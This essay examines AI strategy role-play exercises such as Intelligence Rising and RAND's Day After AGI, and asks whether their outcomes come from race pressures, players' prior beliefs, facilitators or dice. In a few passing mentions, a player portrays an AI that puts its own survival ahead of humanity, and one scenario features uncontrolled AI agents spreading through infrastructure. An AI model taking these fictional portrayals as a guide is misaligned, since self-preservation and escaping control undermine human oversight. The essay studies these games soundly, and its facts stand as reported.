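# How the choice of players and run-to-run variance shape the results of AI strategy role-play exercises

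## How an AI strategy role-play produces an outcome

An AI strategy role-play exercise is a structured session in which people act as governments, technology companies or officials while an imagined course of AI development unfolds. Organisers also call it a tabletop exercise or a game. It descends from the military wargame, which dates from late eighteenth-century Prussia, and researchers have run AI versions since at least 2017. In many of these exercises, the United States, China and their leading companies race to build a very powerful AI system, and the players decide how fast to go, what to share with a rival and whether to stop.

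Some designers built their games mainly for teaching, but people also cite the results as evidence about the world. Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), reported that six years of one such game validated the fear that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. Whether a game can validate that fear depends on what produces its results. If almost any group of people in that position ends up racing, the position probably matters a good deal. The outcome is weaker evidence about AI, and mostly reflects one particular session, if it changes with the players, the person running the session or a die roll.

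A session starts with a scenario, which describes the world when play begins, and role briefs, which tell players which actor they play and what that actor wants. A run is one complete play-through by one group. Play proceeds in turns, each representing anything from a week to two years. Players talk, bargain and commit to actions. The facilitator, who presents the scenario and guides the discussion, then usually decides what those actions lead to. This step is called adjudication, and it can rely on rules, dice or the facilitator's own judgement. The consequences become the starting point of the next turn. The outcome of a run is how it ends or what its players decide, such as an agreement, a war, the release of a dangerous system or a recommendation to a president.

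The role brief influences players before they start bargaining. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, cite an experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people who saw the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their assigned role. In their own early games, Avin and colleagues told players to pursue their role's goals within real-world constraints, but without too much caution. As a rule of thumb, one in ten of a player's actions should be one the player considers only 10% likely. They wanted the games to produce surprising cases. That is reasonable for exploring the future, but it makes the ending of any single run a poor forecast.

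### Three formats

Intelligence Rising grew out of free-form sessions that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the structured version, in which two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team writes two policy actions in its own words (hack a rival, pass a law, court foreign researchers) and divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on others. Radically transformative AI, comparable in its effects to the industrial revolution, is at the top of the tree. Teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. Teams can keep some of their moves secret.

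The players' slide deck, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, describes a game of four to six rounds, each lasting about half an hour. A team wins if it safely develops a transformative system, or if it leads the next team by three points in one kind of power (military, cyber, soft or financial) for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone builds the transformative system with too little safety work. The facilitator resolves an action by rolling several six-sided dice, and a five or a six counts as a success.

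The policy research organisation RAND runs a shorter and looser exercise called Day After AGI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it commonly means an AI that matches people at every intellectual task.) *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and the facilitator plays the national security advisor. In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In the second, set a week later, the group learns that the attack came from AI agents that nobody controls and that are spreading. The second turn is part of the prepared scenario, so there is little to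 adjudicate. Play ends after the group recommends a course of action, without testing whether it would have worked.

The third format comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over much of the work of improving itself. According to its *About Us* page, the exercise lasts four hours and suits eight to 14 people. It opens in April 2027, just after a US company has built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The organisation starts there because it regards that month as the last point in its scenario that is even close to a robust prediction. Another version, which the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, opens in January 2028 and covers one to three months per half-hour turn. Its facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and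 rolls dice when the outcome of a contested action is uncertain. The AIs are also a role. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played them, recounts in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk* that he began by rolling dice to determine his character's values. The result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

Published findings also depend on how the runs are recorded and analysed. At RAND, a notetaker records each session and analysts compare the notes from several runs. Intelligence Rising had a form for facilitators to recount the main events of the game and rank the presence of eleven themes, but they completed it for only 17 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover. Three facilitators then wrote down what they thought they had learned, using their own forms to help them remember, and together sorted the answers into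 clusters. The same three people had designed the game and co-wrote the paper, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their findings are therefore recollections, shaped by later reflection, and some concern games for which no form exists.

### Why two runs differ

Run-to-run variance is the amount by which outcomes differ between runs of the same scenario. The source that interests most readers is the situation itself, meaning everything that confronts each group alike: who is ahead, how quickly AI advances, what counts as winning. A result that follows from the situation might carry over to a real race. Even so, somebody wrote the situation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made AI progress in their game faster than their own median estimates, partly to open players' minds to rapid change and partly to keep the geopolitics recognisable. (They add that the sped-up pace later proved surprisingly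 accurate.)

Players bring their own knowledge, temperament and prior beliefs about AI risk or a rival's intentions. Teams in Intelligence Rising most often have two or three members, so one person can have half the say in what a superpower does. Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had some idea of what a US president cares about but were much less familiar with the concerns of a technology executive or the head of an AI laboratory.

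The mix of people in a group can have its own effect, because the same person may argue hard among equals and keep quiet in front of a former cabinet official. The four RAND groups had very different mixes. In the third, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts and one was a current or former official. All 11 participants in the fourth were current or former officials. If those two groups had recommended different things, rank, profession and deference could each have explained the difference.

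The facilitator also shapes the outcome. Avin and colleagues write that in the free-form games, the consequences of actions depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or picture of how things work. The structured game's rules narrow the facilitator's freedom, but facilitators still differed over, for example, how to resolve the nationalisation of a company and how to settle whether an advanced system was safe. The decision about safety can determine whether humanity survives the game.

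Organisers also change the scenario between runs. Smith and colleagues made small changes between their four runs to sharpen the discussion. Intelligence Rising has gone through five distinct versions for different audiences, according to its page on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Pooling runs that share a name may therefore combine somewhat different exercises.

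The remaining factor is chance. When a five or a six counts as a success, each die has a one-in-three chance of success, and three dice all fail with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. A well-planned operation can therefore fail through bad luck alone. Chance also affects formats without dice, for example through who cancels that morning or who happens to speak first.

### One decision in two runs

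An invented example shows how these sources can be hard to separate. Suppose that in the last turn of a four-team game, a US company has a system that may be radically transformative, but its safety research is only half finished. The facilitator asks the company team whether it wants to release the system now or spend another turn on safety while a Chinese rival catches up.

In the first run, the team is an entrepreneur and two students. One turn earlier, a Chinese attempt to steal the company's research succeeded on a roll of five, so the team believes its lead is nearly gone. The entrepreneur says that waiting means losing, the students go along, and the team releases the system. This facilitator gives substantial credit for half-finished safety work and rules that the system is safe on a roll of three or higher on one die. The roll is a four, and the run ends with a safe release and American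 dominance.

In the second run the theft failed, on a roll of two. The team is an engineer who has worked on AI safety and two civil servants who are used to asking for clearance. The organiser has meanwhile added a sentence to the scenario, because the first group seemed confused, saying that inspectors can tell whether a data centre is training a new model. The engineer proposes a delay, the civil servants take the idea to the US government team, and the China team accepts inspections. The run ends in an agreement. (This would be an unusual ending for Intelligence Rising, whose facilitators saw no team delay such a release over imminent safety concerns.)

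One run ended in a race and the other in an agreement, and there is no way to say why. If the theft had failed in the first run, the entrepreneur would have lost his best argument. If he had been seated with the engineer, the two might have argued until time ran out, which neither would have done alone with the students. Without the added sentence, the China team might have refused inspections. The facilitators could also have set different odds. If the team in the second run had released the system and the facilitator had required a roll of five or higher, the same decision, with the same safety work behind it, would have had a two-in-three chance of being safe under the first facilitator and a one-in-three chance under the second.

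Even with all of that held fixed, the die roll can change the outcome. If both groups had released the system under the first facilitator's ruling, the probability that one run ended safely and the other in catastrophe would have been 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, or about 44%. Someone comparing the two endings might then look for the cause in the groups rather than the die.

The effect of the situation is harder to see because the situation was nearly the same in both runs. Both company teams had to weigh safety against a rival's progress, and that pressure may well have come from the set-up. To find out, an organiser would have to change the set-up, for example by removing the rival, keep everything else as similar as possible, and use more than a couple of runs to see whether decisions changed.

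### Outcomes, themes and what counts as one observation

The two invented runs end differently but share a theme, which is an issue, argument or behaviour that comes up whatever the ending. In both, people worried about what the rival would do next. Runs share themes more easily than outcomes because each run has one ending but can include many themes, and a theme only has to come up to count. Avin and colleagues list 21 topics from their free-form games, ranging from espionage to religion, and say that a single game often touched on five or more.

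The AI Futures Project describes a similar pattern in its exercise. Cyberattacks occur in every run, which is not very surprising given that the story opens with the successful theft of an AI. Taiwan is invaded in some runs, and a few escalate to a world war. Most runs end with the development of superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, but whether it follows human intentions varies.

All four groups in RAND's exercise discussed who had launched the attack and whether China was involved. Smith and colleagues report that participants favoured mobilising against China if it was responsible, but cooperating rapidly with China if a rogue AI was. Groups that agree attribution matters could therefore still choose opposite policies. The organisers had also raised the question of attribution themselves, since the scenario left the attacker unnamed and asked players how to respond to the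 uncertainty. A finding of this kind can help someone decide what the government should be able to find out in a crisis, but it is much less useful for predicting what the government would do.

For outcomes, the unit of observation is the run. Two observations are independent if, once the general set-up is known, learning one doesn't help in guessing the other. Observations of players in the same run are not independent, because the players hear the same briefing and the same persuasive speaker and are subject to the same dice rolls. If the facilitator rules that a theft has succeeded, the ruling shifts everyone's later choices together. A run therefore produces one outcome, however many people play. The conference games of Intelligence Rising had 20 to 60 participants, and each game had a single ending.

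Counting teams instead does not solve the problem, because teams may not act independently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed the Chinese government team and the Chinese company team effectively acting as one, often at the same table, without being told to. Answers that players write privately before any discussion can be counted separately, but only as evidence of what the players believed when they arrived. The ending of the run is still one observation.

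Runs can also depend on each other. The Intelligence Rising facilitators regularly exchanged lessons, and they accept that this makes their reflections less than independent. They also recruited many groups by word of mouth from circles already interested in AI risk. Their 43 games therefore provide at most 43 independent outcomes, and probably fewer.

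## The view that recurring outcomes reveal the pressures of an AI race

The main argument for treating AI strategy role-plays as evidence about the world is that groups with little in common keep reaching similar outcomes. A team playing an AI company can lose its lead within a turn, while the harm from an unsafe system is uncertain and falls on everyone. A real executive might face much the same trade-off, whatever their beliefs about AI. On this view, a real race would push decision-makers toward the same choices the players make.

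Most of the evidence comes from Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on almost 200 hours of play, with groups ranging from insurers and AI companies to students. They concluded that information and lobbying alone won't change how people develop AI. Governments and developers respond to incentives, so the incentives have to change. They think the main actors start out with strong reasons to compete, but that a race isn't inevitable and good outcomes almost always require these actors to coordinate.

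Some of the team's older observations also support this view. In almost all of the early structured games that Avin and colleagues describe, players kept putting as much research capacity as they could into more advanced AI, even when the value of an advance was unclear and earlier advances had proved risky. In the free-form games, the designers also tried roles that had neither advanced AI research nor the power to govern it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that those players had very few useful actions and tended not to affect the outcome much. Adding players seems to have mattered little as long as the same few powerful actors were in the game.

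The free-form games also complicate the argument. Avin and colleagues found it difficult to identify patterns in them, and patterns began to emerge only after the designers had fixed the list of actors and drawn up a technology tree. The added structure may have removed noise that hid the pressures of a race, or it may have created those pressures. Comparing the two formats can't settle this, because the free-form scenarios differed from each other in many ways.

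### What kept happening

When research was public, the technology companies almost always began to race each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the companies poached researchers from competitors and favoured projects that would speed up their later research. The companies also spent a fair amount of time persuading their own government and the rival one that AI safety mattered. Near the end of the game, companies trying to build radically transformative AI either ignored safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to share the cost.

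Teams usually split into blocs along national lines. The Chinese company tended to do what its government asked, while the US government's players often had to spend the early turns persuading American companies to join forces. The companies generally sided with Western governments, but they often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and they acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. The facilitators list the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system) and of secret research methods among the most common events in all games. In most games, teams used underhanded tactics in private while criticising other teams' ethics in public.

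In "quite a few games", the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from completing a transformative system. A government that expects a rival's system to bring the rival permanent dominance may see the system's release as a threat to its existence, and an attack beforehand as self-defence. Making the system safe doesn't remove this motive, since a safe system would still give the rival dominance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that they frequently saw strong safety efforts fail because a state that was behind started a conflict. For this reason, they came to regard an agreement that guarantees each side's autonomy as critical.

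Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When teams did sign one, at least one party with significant research capacity usually defected. The facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it was complying. Negotiations that began near the end of a game generally failed to satisfy both states. Some produced a hasty deal, which often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes.

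More than one team often completed a transformative system on the final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and the story ended badly if any of the systems was unsafe. The danger rises quickly with the number of teams. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 0.8² = 64% with two teams and 0.8³ = 51% with three, so two fairly careful teams could create more risk than a single team that was slightly careless.

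Government policy was mostly reactive. Players on government teams struggled to invent effective regulation, and some were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were pursuing large-scale automation of jobs. This result partly reflects the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments acted early. The players could have acted early, so their failure to do so is still informative, but the designers built in the penalty for being slow.

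The patterns that nobody wrote into the rules are better evidence for the view. These include the close Chinese bloc and the companies' tendency to preach safety and then cut corners. Companies generally behaved less responsibly than either government, especially near the end. If the players for every role came from the same pool of people, this suggests that the role affected what they did. Another possible explanation is that the players had all heard that technology companies behave this way and acted it out.

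### What changed from game to game

The racers varied from game to game. In some games, governments left AI largely to the companies, which raced each other. In most, states competed through their companies, using funding, contracts or partnerships. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that states raced each other directly in "a large minority of games", often nationalising companies because they had better research capacity than the states.

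Nationalisation went differently in China and the United States. China often took over its companies, and the other players accepted it. American governments tended to try late and settle for some form of partnership, in which the state protected the companies but often left them the final decision about release. Part of this difference came from the facilitators, who required an American team to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Any finding that nationalisation is harder in the United States therefore partly reflects the facilitators' own assumptions.

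Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and AI companies need them. In around a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team's need for computing power led it to invade the island and seize its chip factories. Yet the facilitators list Taiwan as a subject that often comes up without determining the result, because losing chips tended to slow AI development without stopping it. If they are right, this is one of the better arguments for the view, since groups made very different decisions about war and still continued towards the same technology.

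American elections had larger effects. One takes place every two turns, or four years of game time, and a die roll adjusted for circumstances such as unemployment decides the winner. The US team may then have to portray a president from the other party. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and existing agreements, and that such games tended to end badly. But the size of the effect typically depended on how the players portrayed the new president, which varied. Even American players were not good at switching quickly between parties.

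The facilitators think the portrayals vary because it is uncertain what such a president would really do, and they take this as further evidence that American political stability matters. They may be right, but the variation also means that a die roll, followed by two or three people's idea of a politician, could decide whether an international agreement survived. Gruetzemacher told Axios that who is in power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the view, that the situation leads almost any group to the same ending.

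The endings also varied because of dice. In virtually all of the games that involved a race, late negotiations or a broken agreement, humanity's survival depended on a roll. Even when an agreement to slow down held, the facilitator typically still rolled to determine how the story ended. The view is therefore more convincing as a claim about what teams decide before the roll (to compete, to conceal their research, to release a system) than about how the world ends up.

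### Why nobody waited

One of those decisions, whether to delay a release for safety reasons, apparently never varied. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to release a radically transformative system the option to delay. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that imminent safety concerns never led a team to do so.

Ignorance probably doesn't explain why players release the system despite the danger. Many of them came from backgrounds where people know about AI safety, and those playing companies had often spent the game talking about it. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety, although the facilitators allow that this might reflect a player's own views or a cynical attempt to gain influence.

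A small calculation shows how a race could have this effect. Suppose a company believes that its system has a 60% chance of being safe today and would have a 90% chance after another turn of safety work. There is a 50% chance that a rival overtakes it during that turn and releases a system that is only 60% likely to be safe. Let the company value its own safe success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a safe success by the rival at *v*. Releasing now is worth 0.6. Waiting is worth

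0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 × *v* = 0.45 + 0.3*v*.

Waiting is better for the company only if *v* is above 0.5. A company that considers a rival's safe victory less than half as good as its own will release the system, even though it knows that doing so carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. Humanity would be better off if the company waited, because the chance of a safe outcome would rise from 60% to 75% (45% + 30%).

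The numbers are invented, but they help show what the two sides disagree about. The 50% chance of being overtaken is part of the situation, while *v* depends partly on the players, since some people would be content to see a rival succeed safely and others would be horrified. The game's victory conditions also reward beating the other teams, which lowers *v* for anyone playing to win. A defender of the view can reply that so many groups must have included people with quite different values of *v*, and still nobody waited. A sceptic can answer that people playing a competitive company may all adopt a low *v* during the game.

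The finding also doesn't cover games that ended before anyone had a system to release, as occasionally happened when one team gained overwhelming cyber power. It leaves open whether a team ever waited for some other reason, such as an unfinished negotiation. The number of times a team refused to wait could be below 43, because the facilitators offered the choice in almost all games but not all of them, or above 43, because some games had several teams ready to release on the same turn.

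The setting may also have contributed. The choice usually came up after hours of play, when the session was nearly over, and some players may just have wanted to see what would happen. Promises to cooperate are also less credible when everyone knows it is the last turn, because no one can punish a player who breaks them. Real governments and companies wouldn't know which turn was the last.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also write that pausing AI development before anyone reaches a transformative system frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented a catastrophe. This is consistent with the claim that nobody delayed, because that claim is about teams that already had such a system and could use it. A group that pauses in the third turn may never face the choice of whether to delay, or may face it later with most of the safety work finished.

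The calculation above suggests why a pause might be easier to accept at the earlier moment. If the chance of being overtaken during a pause is only 10%, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 × *v*, or 0.81 + 0.06*v*. That is more than 0.6 for any *v* from 0 to 1, so even a company that sees no value in a rival's success should wait. The same people could accept a pause early on and refuse a delay at the end. Whether an early pause does carry less risk of being overtaken would depend on the state of the game, including what the rivals had agreed to and whether anyone could check that they were complying.

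The remark that games with a pause often went well could be true even if only a handful of groups tried one. It's also hard to know how much the pause contributed to those outcomes. Groups that managed to stop early may have been the ones whose players trusted each other from the start, and they might have done well anyway. Avin and colleagues had already noticed that agreements came more easily when players were inclined towards pro-social strategies.

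The facilitators add that these cautious approaches are "perhaps less realistic". They presumably base that judgement on their general picture of politics and business, since the games can't show which behaviour is realistic. If analysts discount the cautious games as unrealistic but take the reckless ones at face value, the games will appear to support the idea that races are hard to stop, whatever the players did.

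### How three facilitators turned 43 games into findings

The study was a structured attempt to collect what the three facilitators remembered. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, led a discussion in which the facilitators settled on three questions: what decision-makers need to hear about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how running the game had changed the facilitators' own thinking. He then gave each facilitator a refresher document containing only the forms that facilitator had filled in after his own games. The facilitators could also consult their reports to clients, which covered about a quarter of the games.

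The facilitators wrote their lists of answers separately. In a joint session, they then added further observations and sorted everything into the twelve clusters of recurring features from which most of the patterns above come.

Writing the lists separately was sensible because it stopped the most talkative person from setting the agenda. The published table gives each trend a description, the related game rules and an example, but it would have been more informative if it also showed how many of the three lists included each item. Attacks by the runner-up, for example, would count for more if all three men had listed them independently than if one had mentioned them and the others had agreed. The observations that came up during the joint session weren't independent.

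The form's questions may also have influenced the lists. They asked facilitators about agreements, military action, espionage and competition for talent, among other themes, and all of these reappear in the clusters. The clusters could still be accurate, but a facilitator who has repeatedly answered a question about espionage will probably recall espionage more easily than something the form never asked about.

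The larger problem is that words such as "most", "often" and "a few" sound like summaries of a tally, but they weren't based on a tally of all 43 games. Most of 43 games means at least 22, and only 17 games have forms. Even if every form had recorded, say, a broken agreement, the forms alone couldn't show that most games had one. The client reports help somewhat, but they covered about 11 games, so at least 15 or so had neither a form nor a report.

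The paper has to rely on memory instead. Its appendix shows that Avin facilitated 20 games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, but 33 of the 43 games had only one of them as facilitator, and all three worked together just once. "Most games" therefore combines the impressions of three people who had mostly seen different games. The earliest game was four years old when they submitted the paper in September 2024. Dramatic endings are also easier to remember than dull ones, which could make attacks and betrayals seem more common than they were.

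This problem affects some findings more than others. "In quite a few games" could mean five or 15, and nobody can recover the number for the games without records. The claim that no team delayed is more reliable, because a team that stepped back at the last moment would have been a memorable exception, and a facilitator would have had to forget it or leave it out. But the claim also depends on what a facilitator counts as a delay. Companies often rushed through missing safety research while preparing to release their systems, and another observer might have called some of that waiting.

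The facilitators acknowledge that they pushed the game's stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. One of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and a story in which everyone cooperates from the first turn would probably do that less well. On the other hand, the games seem to have changed the facilitators' minds about some things. They became significantly more worried about a war over AI. Despite their strong commitment to Western values, they also became more accepting of China winning a race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They would be less likely to report such changes if the games had only reflected their existing opinions. But relations between the two countries and AI were also changing during those four years, and the facilitators were following both.

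The same team has announced research that relies less on its own memory. CSER says that its evaluation includes observation during play and surveys of participants before and after the game, and it promises a series of academic publications. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe separate work, using surveys and interviews, that is meant to measure how the game influences players. Researchers could match players' answers from before the game with what their teams later did, to see whether the people most worried about unsafe AI were any slower to release it. Such a study still wouldn't supply the missing counts of attacks or agreements.

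## The view that outcomes mostly reflect what players already believe

Groups may keep reaching similar outcomes because their members started with similar beliefs. Nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI is, how long a lead would last or what a rival intends, so no scenario can settle these questions. Players have to answer them themselves, and they tend to rely on what they already think. On this view, an exercise is closer to an elaborate survey than to an experiment, and an organiser who invited different people would get different results.

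The outcome can reflect what players already believe even when they aren't careless or stubborn. Suppose two players agree that speeding up AI development would make the United States 30 percentage points more likely to stay ahead of China, and that a global catastrophe would be ten times as bad as falling behind. One thinks speeding up would add 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and the other thinks it would add 10. If falling behind counts as a harm of 1, speeding up has an expected benefit of 0.3 for both players. The expected harm is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for the first player and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the second. The first should therefore recommend speeding up and the second shouldn't, although they heard the same briefing and neither made a reasoning mistake. If the exercise ends with a recommendation, nothing in play will show whose risk estimate was right.

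### Two Moonshots

The best evidence for the view comes from a second scenario in RAND's Day After AGI series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a crash programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US AI company asks the government for direct support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

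Both turns rest on claims that players had to judge for themselves. China's deadline might be unrealistic, and the company has an obvious interest in calling its system AGI. Players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

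The players disagreed about their aims. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured countering China's progress or accelerating America's. Players who stressed safety risks wanted to move towards an understanding with China, even if that could mean giving up some of America's advantage.

Other judgements had similar effects. Predd, Chessen and Smith report that players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players' views about that advantage also influenced how seriously they took options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Their estimates of how much time they had depended partly on how they defined AGI. People usually bring such a definition with them, so two players could disagree about the urgency of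 the crisis before anyone had briefed them on it.

RAND's format leaves players plenty of room to act on their personal views. In their report on the rogue-AI scenario, Smith and colleagues call it light role-play, in which players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to follow those interests or imitate anyone who has held the post. Some other groups in the series don't play officials and draw on their own experience instead.

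The invitations may also have narrowed the range of beliefs among players. For the rogue-AI runs, RAND began with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added agencies whose national security work AGI might affect. It also followed up recommendations from invitees and its own AI experts, and approached policymakers who had already shown an interest in AI. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, but it probably also favours those who consider advanced AI important and know others who agree.

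Outcomes that reflect players' beliefs are useful if the organiser wants to learn what informed people think. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite E. M. Bartels's classification of policy games, which includes a type meant to draw out experts' mental models of a problem. A game of that type succeeds when it reveals what the players believe. The problem arises when someone cites the result as evidence of how a real race would affect people with different beliefs.

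### Why the split is only an association

Predd, Chessen and Smith write that players' priorities "motivated" their recommendations, which is a natural way to describe what people said in the room. But nobody gave otherwise similar players different beliefs and compared their advice. Several other explanations would also account for the split.

The recommendation may have come before the safety concern. A player who already favours a deal with China will cite safety in arguing for it, because safety is the best argument available. The concern and the recommendation then appear together in the notes, but changing the player's mind about the danger might not change the recommendation.

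The assigned role could also be responsible, since someone playing the defence secretary has a reason to emphasise China even under light role-play. A player's career could have a similar effect. Someone who has spent 20 years in military planning may have learned both to worry about rivals and to prefer forceful responses, so the career rather than the belief might have produced the advice.

Players may also have formed their views during the session, perhaps after an expert's briefing or a colleague's persuasive speech. In that case beliefs did influence the outcome, but not the beliefs players held when the organiser invited them. The same people might have split differently on another day.

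It also matters whether members of the two camps played in the same runs. Players in the same run faced the same situation, so a disagreement among them must come from something else, such as their beliefs or roles. If whole groups leaned one way or the other instead, the comparison would rest on only six groups, and one forceful participant could explain a group's leaning. The report's key takeaways pool the participants from all six runs.

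An organiser could rule out some of these explanations with little effort. Before hearing the scenario, players could rate in writing the danger of unsafe AI and the danger of falling behind China, and then draw their roles at random. If the ratings still predicted the recommendations, the assigned role and the discussion would no longer be good explanations. A player's career still could be, because organisers can't assign careers at random.

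Players with different beliefs still agreed on some things. Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, writes that common themes emerged across the six runs: the government would need credible technical verification, ways of working with AI companies, rapid analysis of threats and the capacity to act quickly. That makes sense, because someone who wants to outpace China and someone who wants a deal with it both need to know whether a claim to have built AGI is true. The agreement is evidence against the idea that players only repeat their opinions, but it doesn't cover the decision itself. RAND's notetakers also look specifically for capabilities that players wish they had, which makes such agreement easier to find.

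The players' disagreement may predate the exercise. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe debates about AGI strategy as polarized. Organizers who invite players from that field should therefore expect them to disagree, whatever the scenario.

### Who played Intelligence Rising

The argument that outcomes mostly reflect players' existing beliefs matters most for Intelligence Rising, because its facilitators draw conclusions from so many games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the groups that played the 43 games.

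| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tank or NGO | 7 |
| University course | 7 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 |
| Student group | 6 |
| Conference | 5 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Courses and student groups account for 19 of the games. The list has no category for governments, although officials may have taken part in some of the other groups. Twenty-one games took place in the UK, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden and one each in France and Singapore, and eight were fully remote. None took place in China, although half of the teams in each standard game represented it. The facilitators say their players have tended to be younger, more educated and more affluent people in Europe and North America.

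Most groups also knew the subject well. In at least ten of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to join those fields, and in another 14 at least a couple of players belonged to one of these categories, leaving at most four games with no such players. In at least 25 games, therefore, most players had chosen AI as a career or were preparing for one.

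All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as a main concern. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say people in this community are generally very interested in AI risks and many work on them directly. The conference games were much larger than the others, which usually had eight to 12 players. They were only 12% of the games but probably included between a fifth and a half of all the players, which matters for any impression the facilitators formed of how players in general behave.

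Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that this expertise made the games more realistic. It may have, since a player who understands how companies train AI systems will come up with better moves. But people who know a lot about AI risk often studied it because they were already worried about it. Experts therefore bring both better information and particular concerns, and because almost every group had some of each, comparing the games can't separate their effects.

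If players share an outlook, separate groups could also agree with one another, and that agreement could be mistaken for an effect of the situation. Suppose an organiser randomly draws six groups of 11, with no members in common, from a pool in which 80% of people favour accelerating AI development, and each group recommends whatever most of its members favour. Each group has about a 99% chance of recommending acceleration, and there is about a 93% chance that all six do. If a second organiser drew six groups in the same way from a pool in which only 20% favoured acceleration, there would be about a 93% chance that all six recommended against it.

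With a pool divided 60 to 40, each group would have about a 75% chance of recommending acceleration, and the chance of six identical results would be about 18%. Real groups also argue, defer and compromise, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that agreement between groups means little without knowing how similar their members were to begin with. A mix of insurers, students and AI engineers is weak evidence of variety if most of them came to the game through an interest in AI risk.

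### Where beliefs seem to show

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that players' backgrounds significantly influenced their approach. Players with a technical AI background often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business tended to emphasise governance structures or market dynamics. This is an impression, and the facilitators may have noticed what they expected of an engineer or a civil servant. It also concerns what players paid attention to rather than how the exercises ended. A group of engineers focused on research and a group of lawyers focused on regulation could both end up releasing an unsafe system.

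Players also resisted some possible futures, such as one they often pushed back on, in which a single company became rich enough to effectively control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the players may have judged the market correctly or may have found such an extreme outcome hard to imagine, and they cite the East India Company as a precedent. Players who refuse to take a possibility seriously will seldom act on it, so its absence from the results would partly reflect their disbelief.

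The portrayal of China is a more important case. The players were mostly from the United States and Europe, and the facilitators found that many were much more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. They add that it isn't clear whether confidence made a portrayal accurate. They also report that China teams tended to prioritize making AI systems safe, and that the games China won were often ones in which players had reduced the safety risks as far as possible.

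This may reflect the advantages of a state that can direct its companies. It may also reflect what people in London or Brussels with an interest in AI safety imagine the Chinese government would do, or what they would do themselves if they ran a state without elections. The close cooperation between the Chinese government and Chinese company teams could also come from players' ideas of how China works. Results from groups of Chinese players would be an obvious comparison.

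The safety advocate who appeared in almost every game also fits this view. If at least 39 of 43 games included people working in AI or training to do so, at least one player would usually care about safety regardless of the situation. However, the facilitators report that a team sometimes took up safety only midway through the game, perhaps because players had begun to recognise the risks, so the advocate's concern in those games may have come from playing.

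Other observations support the same conclusion. In the first couple of turns, especially in games played before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, players usually worried about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. As the technology in the game advanced, their concern shifted to catastrophic risks. The players stayed the same, so something in the game must have prompted the change, even if they already knew about those risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that players tended to arrive with some confidence about how AI would develop and came to appreciate how uncertain it is.

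Players' prior knowledge may still have affected the course of a game. The facilitators saw players' knowledge of AI risk increase over the four years, and found better-informed groups tended to concentrate on the harder problems of racing and coordination. But the facilitators were also gaining experience, and AI was heavily covered in the news, so they can't attribute the change to the players alone.

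### Safety-minded players who raced anyway

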